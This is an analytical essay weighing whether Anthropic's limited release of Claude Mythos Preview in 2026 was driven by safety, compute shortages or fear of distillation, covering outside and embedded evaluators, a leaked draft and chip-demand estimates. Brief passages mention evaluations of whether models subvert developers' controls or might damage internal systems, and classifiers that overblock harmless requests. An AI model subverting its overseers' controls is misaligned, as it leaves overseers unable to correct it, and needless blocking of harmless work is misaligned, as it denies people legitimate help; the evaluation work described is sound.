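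Outside testers' results can weaken a safety explanation more easily than they can confirm one. If a developer says it is holding back a dangerous model and competent testers find that the model can do nothing dangerous, the explanation becomes less credible, although the developer may have believed it at the time. If the testers agree that the model is dangerous, a chip shortage could still have determined the release date, because the developer also needs chips to run the model.

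Evaluators sometimes disagree with a developer about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, used non-public data to review part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Such findings can support or undermine a developer's claim that its own thresholds are the reason for a delay.

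Test results alone don't determine a release date. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) argues that deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement. Two companies could have identical results and release months apart because one accepts more risk.

The terms of an evaluation also affect what the public learns. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the post, so readers can take them into account.

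### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access". It also says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, and lists information about computing as an example of commercially sensitive material. Without that information, the public can't rule out a chip shortage.

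A month later, OpenAI announced its own pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for its team of six. All four are about whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone would notice, so they don't cover why OpenAI releases a model when it does.

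Many of the pilot's rules would hinder anyone who did ask that question. Reasons for a launch date come up mostly in conversations between employees, and no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. It also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

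Transluce has six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of OpenAI models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. A model that OpenAI is holding back is internal-only, so the public won't learn what Transluce found about it while the delay lasts. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

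OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce, which isn't being paid for the work, will also report which access requests OpenAI declined. For now, the limits on access may be too tight to answer even the questions the pilot covers. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

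METR also assesses several companies together, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically, not to follow public releases. That makes sense for tracking danger, since companies use powerful models internally long before they sell them, but it is less helpful for explaining a particular launch.

### Disclosures that would settle motive

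Evaluators also need a clear claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't usually make structured claims about safety that others can cleanly verify or falsify. The same is true of what they say about delays. A developer that wanted people to believe its explanation could disclose:

- the date on which it met each condition for each group of users, from records made at the time;
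- the release criteria it wrote before testing, along with the date and result of each test;
- how busy its chips were at peak hours during the delay, and how many it reserved for research;
- its forecast of the chips needed for the next group of users, and the delivery dates it expected;
- when it gave a government or regulator access, and when it got an answer;
- how many paying customers it turned away, and on what grounds;
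- the document in which executives chose the date, including the earlier dates they rejected and why.

The dates when the chips arrived, the safety tests ended and the product was finished would show which condition was met last. The document recording the launch decision matters most for motive, because testing can continue after the chips arrive whether or not the company cares much about the results. If executives rejected an earlier launch date because of a test result, even though they would have had enough chips and a finished product by then, that would be very strong evidence of a safety decision.

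Developers won't want to publish most of this, since rivals could use the chip figures. An evaluator with access to the records could publish only the order and timing of events, for example that the safety review ended 19 days after the servers were ready. That would reveal very little about the company's capacity, but it would show that the servers didn't delay the launch.

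## Claude Mythos Preview: a disputed case

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model was too good at hacking for a general release. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity, and White House officials later raised the same doubt. A third possibility is that Anthropic wanted to stop rivals from copying the model. The dispute is unusually well documented, partly because Anthropic accidentally published an early account of the model 12 days before the launch.

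### The leaked draft

Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had exposed an unpublished blog post about its next model. A default setting in the company's publishing system had made nearly 3,000 internal files public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

In the draft, Anthropic described a model larger and more capable than its Opus models, then its best. It called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". The Information also quotes the phrase "a large, compute-intensive model".

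In the draft, Anthropic also wrote that the model was far ahead of any other at hacking, and that more models would follow that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. It planned to start with a small group of customers who would evaluate the model for cybersecurity work, and then gradually widen access through its API.

Anthropic wrote the draft before anyone had accused it of using safety as an excuse, so the draft is more believable than most later statements. The company was still considering it for publication, so it wasn't a private confession. The sentence about efficiency is the best evidence for a capacity problem, because in it Anthropic puts lower running costs before a general release. But Anthropic didn't write that cost was the only obstacle, and a chip shortage doesn't explain why it would begin with cybersecurity customers.

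When Fortune asked about the model, a spokesperson said Anthropic was "being deliberate about how we release it" because of the model's capabilities. The spokesperson didn't mention the cost in the quoted statement.

### The decision in April

Anthropic's plan in April was stricter than the one in the draft. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic no longer planned to open the API gradually, and said it did not intend to make Mythos Preview generally available.

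Releasing models of this class more widely still depended on stronger safeguards, which Anthropic planned to try first on a new, less risky Opus model.

The change of plan is some evidence that safety mattered. Anthropic already knew the model was expensive when it wrote the draft, so the expense alone doesn't explain why the plan became more restrictive. Anthropic may have learned more about the model's hacking abilities in the meantime, but the shortage may also have worsened. On 2 April, Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages.

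Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview attributes the decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills. That word leaves room for other reasons, which the company didn't name there. A footnote adds that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's policy on severe risks. Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed known and new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that speeds up AI research. It judged the risk of catastrophe low in all of these categories, which did not include hacking.

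So Anthropic could have released the model without breaking its own policy. This makes the decision look more like voluntary restraint, but it also makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic had no threshold for hacking that outsiders could compare the model with, whereas OpenAI had one when it slowed GPT-6 Astra. A company short of chips could just as easily have called its decision a safety measure.

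The system card shows that Anthropic was worried early. Before letting most employees use an early version on 24 February, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, which it had never done for an earlier model. The check came a month before the leak, so it couldn't have been meant to impress the public. However, it dealt with the model's own behaviour and not with hackers, so it is weak evidence about the public release.

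### How dangerous the model was

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a machine. Developers had fixed the flaws in all three examples before Anthropic described them.

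The number of flaws found in the Firefox browser gives a rough comparison between models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said an earlier model had found about 20. Mythos Preview found 271, according to Emily Chang's interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

Speed also matters, because attackers often exploit known flaws that many people have been slow to patch. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the model took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known Windows flaw in one of Anthropic's tests. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said companies used to have a week or two to install a fix, according to Lichtenberg's *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (2026).

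These results come from Anthropic, which benefits if its model looks powerful. Government and other outside groups also tested the model before the launch. Lichtenberg reported that in tests by the British government, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Mythos at carrying out a complete cyberattack. The British tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was dangerous, and the testers had no product to sell. But the tests also weaken the case for continuing to withhold Mythos, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5. As with GPT-2, further delay protects less once others have released similar models, though how much less depends on how well GPT-5.5's safeguards worked.

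Aisle, a security company, reproduced some of Anthropic's published examples with smaller models. This is a fair challenge, because finding a flaw that a smaller model can also identify doesn't by itself prove that Mythos Preview brought a new danger. But anyone who repeats a published example already knows there is a flaw to find and usually has a good idea where it is. The difficult part is searching a whole operating system without that help, and Anthropic said its model made nearly all of its discoveries without human steering. A better test would give both models the same large body of unexamined code and count the real flaws and false alarms from each.

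The independent developer Simon Willison accepted Anthropic's reasoning on the day of the launch, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". This was an informed opinion, not a test, but it shows that someone with no stake in the company found the danger plausible.

### The case for a chip shortage

The newsletter BEP Research argued on 7 April that hardware was the main constraint and that Anthropic's pricing page was more important than its announcement. After the partners used up their free credits, Mythos Preview would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Anthropic's Opus models.

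Price is a poor measure of what a model costs to run, because a company can also charge more for a better product. But if the costs differed by the same factor as the prices, a customer who moved from Opus to Mythos and generated as many tokens as before would use as much hardware as five Opus customers. Anthropic was already having trouble serving the customers it had.

Amodei's figures allow a rough estimate of the shortage. He told Chang that Anthropic had planned for its computing capacity to grow tenfold in a year, but that its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Tenfold growth in a year is about 1.8 times per quarter. If Anthropic began the year with just enough chips and use grew in line with revenue, it could have met only about 60% of demand by the end of March. Amodei denied that the company had bought too little by any reasonable standard, since nobody could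 sensibly have planned for such growth. He may be right, but Anthropic still had too few chips.

The Financial Times also linked the limited release to Anthropic's ability to serve the model reliably. Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI told investors limited compute caused the delay. As a competitor, OpenAI could judge better than most how many chips a model of this size needs. But it was also competing with Anthropic for investors, and it would benefit if they believed this explanation, because Anthropic would look both less careful and less able to grow.

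A shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic refused to sell the model to the public at any price. It could have opened the API and charged enough to keep demand within its capacity. At five times the price of Opus, a chip running Mythos would have earned as much as one running Opus, even if it produced only a fifth as many tokens. Anthropic instead promised its partners up to $100 million in free credits. That figure is the list price of the tokens, so the credits cost Anthropic less, but a company that only lacked chips would have had more reason to sell those tokens than to give them away.

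Still, Anthropic could have had capacity reasons for avoiding a public launch. It couldn't know how many customers would pay the high price, and underestimating the number would have made its existing products even less reliable.

Project Glasswing's rule that partners could use Mythos Preview only for defensive cybersecurity also fits a compute shortage quite well. A bank could use the model to search its systems for flaws but not to write an ordinary app, so the rule banned harmless work while allowing the kind Anthropic considered dangerous. It kept total use low, as a company short of chips would want. The rule may also have had a safety purpose, because misuse is easier to spot when every request should be about the same kind of work.

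### Protection against copying

To copy a model by distillation, a rival needs a large number of the model's answers, which it can collect through an ordinary API account. Collecting them would be much harder if Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to known organisations.

Anthropic had reasons to worry about copying. It wrote in June that it had already found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities for competing models in authoritarian countries. Lichtenberg reported that in May, Amodei guessed Chinese models were six to 12 months behind Anthropic's and other American developers one to three months behind. Copying could have helped the Chinese developers catch up considerably sooner.

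The list of partners fits this explanation less well, because it included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic. That makes a general fear of rivals unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a fear of copying by Chinese companies. A contract that allows only cybersecurity work gives some protection against copying by partners, and Anthropic could have sued a partner that broke it.

There is also no direct evidence that copying affected the decision in April. The Glasswing announcement doesn't mention it. The best indirect evidence came in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with a classifier against distillation. This shows Anthropic wanted some protection before selling a model of this class to everyone. It doesn't show that the classifier was the last thing to be ready, and Anthropic could probably have attached the same classifier to Mythos Preview. Copying was probably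 a secondary reason for caution.

### Seventy more organisations

In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had access, partly for security reasons, the Wall Street Journal reported. Officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the new organisations without limiting the government's own use of the model, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*.

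The National Security Agency was among the existing users. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* adds that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the chips would take time to arrive.

The officials weren't neutral. The government was fighting Anthropic in court over military use of the company's models, while some agencies wanted as much access to Mythos as they could get. As customers, officials may have noticed slow service or received warnings about limits. But the published reports give the officials' beliefs without any measurements, so their opinion adds only a little to the evidence from the outages.

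The security objection had a stronger basis. That month, Anthropic was investigating a report that a small group in a private online forum had accessed Mythos without permission. Each new organisation adds employees, passwords and suppliers through which access can leak. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had also called an emergency meeting with the heads of large banks about the model's risks, which suggests that the government took the danger seriously, whatever it thought about the chips.

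Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* quotes Anthropic's statement in reply, with some words omitted: "Compute is not a constraint ... and we are engaged in collaborative conversations" with the government about adding organisations. In early May, Amodei went further and said that use of Mythos could grow three or ten times.

Both statements came in a dispute about adding a few dozen partners, and they are believable on that question. Going from 50 organisations to 120 is a 2.4-fold increase, which is within even the lower of Amodei's two figures. Anthropic had also asked to add the organisations itself, and it would have been the first to suffer if it couldn't serve them. By June, about 150 organisations had received access, three times as many as in April. This shows that Anthropic meant what it said about expanding, but it doesn't prove that the company had enough chips in April,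 because it had since gained a lot of new capacity from SpaceX.

### What tenfold growth would cover

The denial is much weaker as evidence about a public release. The free credits give a rough idea of how little the partners were likely to use. At $125 per million output tokens, $100 million buys 800 billion tokens, or 8 billion a day if the partners spend it all on output over 100 days. The table compares this with the hypothetical agent for 10 million users from the discussion of chip shortages, again assuming that each chip produces 250 tokens a second and that peak use is 1.5 times the average.

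| Use of the model | Output tokens per day | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | 8 billion | 560 |
| Three times as much | 24 billion | 1,700 |
| Ten times as much | 80 billion | 5,600 |
| Public agent with 10 million users | 2,000 billion | 138,900 |

With tenfold growth, Anthropic would need fewer than 6,000 chips in this example. The same chips could serve only about 400,000 of the public agent's 10 million users. The chip speed and the 100 days are assumptions, but the public agent would need 250 times as many tokens as the partners at any chip speed. If the partners used up their credits in ten days instead of 100, their daily use would still be only 4% of the public agent's.

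So Amodei could be right about the partners, and OpenAI could be right that Anthropic couldn't serve the model to the public on a large scale. Press reports that set the two claims against each other made them look more contradictory than they were. A better way to settle the matter would have been to ask Amodei whether Anthropic could have offered Mythos Preview to every Claude subscriber that spring. He was unlikely to say yes, because Claude was already running out of capacity so often.

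### What changed in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Project Glasswing. Too much had changed by then for the launch to show which of the competing explanations was right. New classifiers blocked most dangerous requests, and a safeguard against copying was in place. The price had fallen from $25 to $10 per million input tokens and from $125 to $50 per million output tokens. The SpaceX chips had also begun to come into use.

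The price drop is good evidence that the model had become cheaper to run. Anthropic charged 60% less for Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, than for Mythos Preview, though it described Mythos 5 as comparable or somewhat stronger. If the running cost also fell by 60%, the same hardware could serve two and a half times as many tokens. A lower running cost also fits the leaked draft, in which Anthropic planned to improve efficiency before a general release.

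But the savings may be smaller than the difference in price. Free credits covered most of the partners' use of Mythos Preview, so few customers had paid the higher price. Anthropic may also have set it high to discourage heavy use, whereas Fable 5 had to compete with models from OpenAI and Google. Some of the price reduction could therefore be a commercial decision.

Even a real saving is weak evidence of what had delayed the release. A price cut of this kind might have a probability of 0.8 if capacity was the last condition to be met and 0.6 if safety was, because developers make their models cheaper in any case. New safeguards might have a probability of 1 if safety was the last condition and 0.8 if capacity was, because Anthropic would hardly have released the model without them. If we treat the two observations as independent, the probability of seeing both is 0.64 if capacity came last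 and 0.60 if safety did. These numbers are guesses, but similar ones would also leave the odds almost unchanged, because both explanations predict both observations.

Mythos 5 is more informative because Anthropic still offered it only to vetted partners, even though it needs no more computing than Fable 5. It was the direct successor to Mythos Preview, with the same freedom to work on cyberattacks. If Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of cost, it should have lifted the restriction when the cost fell, but it removed only the price barrier and kept the vetting.

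Anthropic continued vetting users after the summer. On 6 October, it announced a larger programme with three levels of access, in which security professionals must qualify to use its best models with fewer blocks on hacking. By then it had bought far more computing capacity, but it still limited the dangerous abilities to users who qualified.

### Partner access

Anthropic's choice of partners fits the safety explanation best. It chose organisations that maintain software many other people depend on, so one repair could protect millions of users. It also invited maintainers of free software, offered them credits and donated another $4 million to open-source security, whereas a company trying to profit from scarce chips would have looked for the customers who would pay most.

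The best argument for a commercial motive is that several partners were valuable to Anthropic in other ways. Amazon and Google supply it with chips. Anthropic sees the financial industry as a key customer, according to Lichtenberg, and JPMorganChase was a launch partner. A free trial of an exclusive model is a good way to win a large bank's business. But these companies also run some of the world's most important software, so they would also belong on a list chosen purely for defense.

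Capacity may have influenced how many organisations Anthropic admitted at first. There's no sign that it stopped the programme from growing, because by late April Anthropic wanted to admit 70 more and the government objected. During that dispute, the need for outside permission probably limited the programme's growth. But part of the government's objection was about chips, so a belief that Anthropic was short of them may have delayed the expansion even if Anthropic had enough for the new partners.

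### General release

General release is harder to judge, because "Mythos" could mean the model as the partners had it or a version with new safeguards.

Anthropic would very probably have kept the partners' version from the public in April even with unlimited computing. It didn't release the equivalent in June or October, when it had more chips and a cheaper model. A shortage may still have made the April decision easier.

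It is harder to explain why the public had to wait until June for a safeguarded version. The strongest argument that a compute shortage caused the delay starts with Anthropic's own draft, in which the company put efficiency before general release. Customers were already facing outages. Amodei told Chang that getting more compute "might just take a month or two", and the public waited about two months. Fable 5 came soon after the SpaceX deal, at a much lower price, and Anthropic still couldn't promise to keep it in subscriptions for more than two weeks. On this view, Anthropic could have shipped a version with rough safeguards in April if it had had enough chips.

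The best argument that safety caused the delay is that Anthropic named the missing safeguards on 7 April, said it would test them on a weaker model first, and released Fable 5 when they were ready. The safeguards were still crude at release and blocked some harmless requests. Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected to block fewer of these requests later. Anthropic knew that this would annoy people, and Fortune (2026) noted that users had complained about overblocking before. Releasing such broad safeguards anyway suggests that the safety team was working on them up to the last moment. If they had been finished weeks earlier and Anthropic had only been waiting for chips, it would have had time to make them more precise.

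However, developers find many false alarms only after launch, so the classifiers might have been just as broad after several more weeks of testing. The argument also applies to chips. Anthropic launched with too few for its subscribers, which suggests that it was short of capacity until launch as well.

Safeguards were the more likely cause of the delay on the API. Anthropic could have limited demand there by price, as it did with every other expensive model, so a compute shortage gave it little reason to wait. The cause is less clear for subscriptions, where a flat monthly fee would have encouraged far more use than Anthropic could serve in April. Even with perfect safeguards, Anthropic probably would have kept Mythos Preview out of most subscriptions or allowed very little use. Either sufficient compute or adequate safeguards could have come last for subscribers, and nothing published so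 far shows which did.

Anthropic's records from May would change this, but Amodei's statement about tenfold growth and OpenAI's memo don't. If the records show that the classifiers passed their tests after the first SpaceX chips were running, the safety account is right for subscribers too. If the classifiers passed first, the public was waiting for safeguards at the beginning but for chips by the end.

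### What the delay cost Anthropic

Amodei returned to the subject in October, after Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, accused Anthropic of caring mainly about winning the race to build superintelligence. Calvin had pointed to the company's enormous computing deals and changes to its safety commitments. Amodei replied with a list of nine decisions that he said had lost the company money or influence. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included turning away companies under Chinese control. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Amodei also said that Anthropic had trained a Mythos-level model by February and kept it from the public for about four months, until its safeguards were ready.

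Four months overstates the wait. Employees got their first early version on 24 February, 15 weeks before the release of Fable 5. Anthropic spent the first six of those weeks testing the model and preparing the launch, and it would have needed some of that time for any new model. The extra wait was probably closer to the nine weeks between 7 April and 9 June. Fable 5 was also a newer and cheaper model, so the public never got the one that had been ready in the spring.

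Nine weeks was still a long time if, as Amodei estimated, other American developers were one to three months behind. Anthropic would have given up most of its lead over them, or perhaps all of it. Amodei told Chang that withholding the model had hurt the company commercially, which is plausible because an early launch can win lasting customers.

The immediate loss of revenue was probably much smaller, because Anthropic's chips were already serving paying customers. Anthropic also kept one of the model's main benefits. Its employees had been using Mythos Preview since February, which could help them build the next model while everyone else waited for access.
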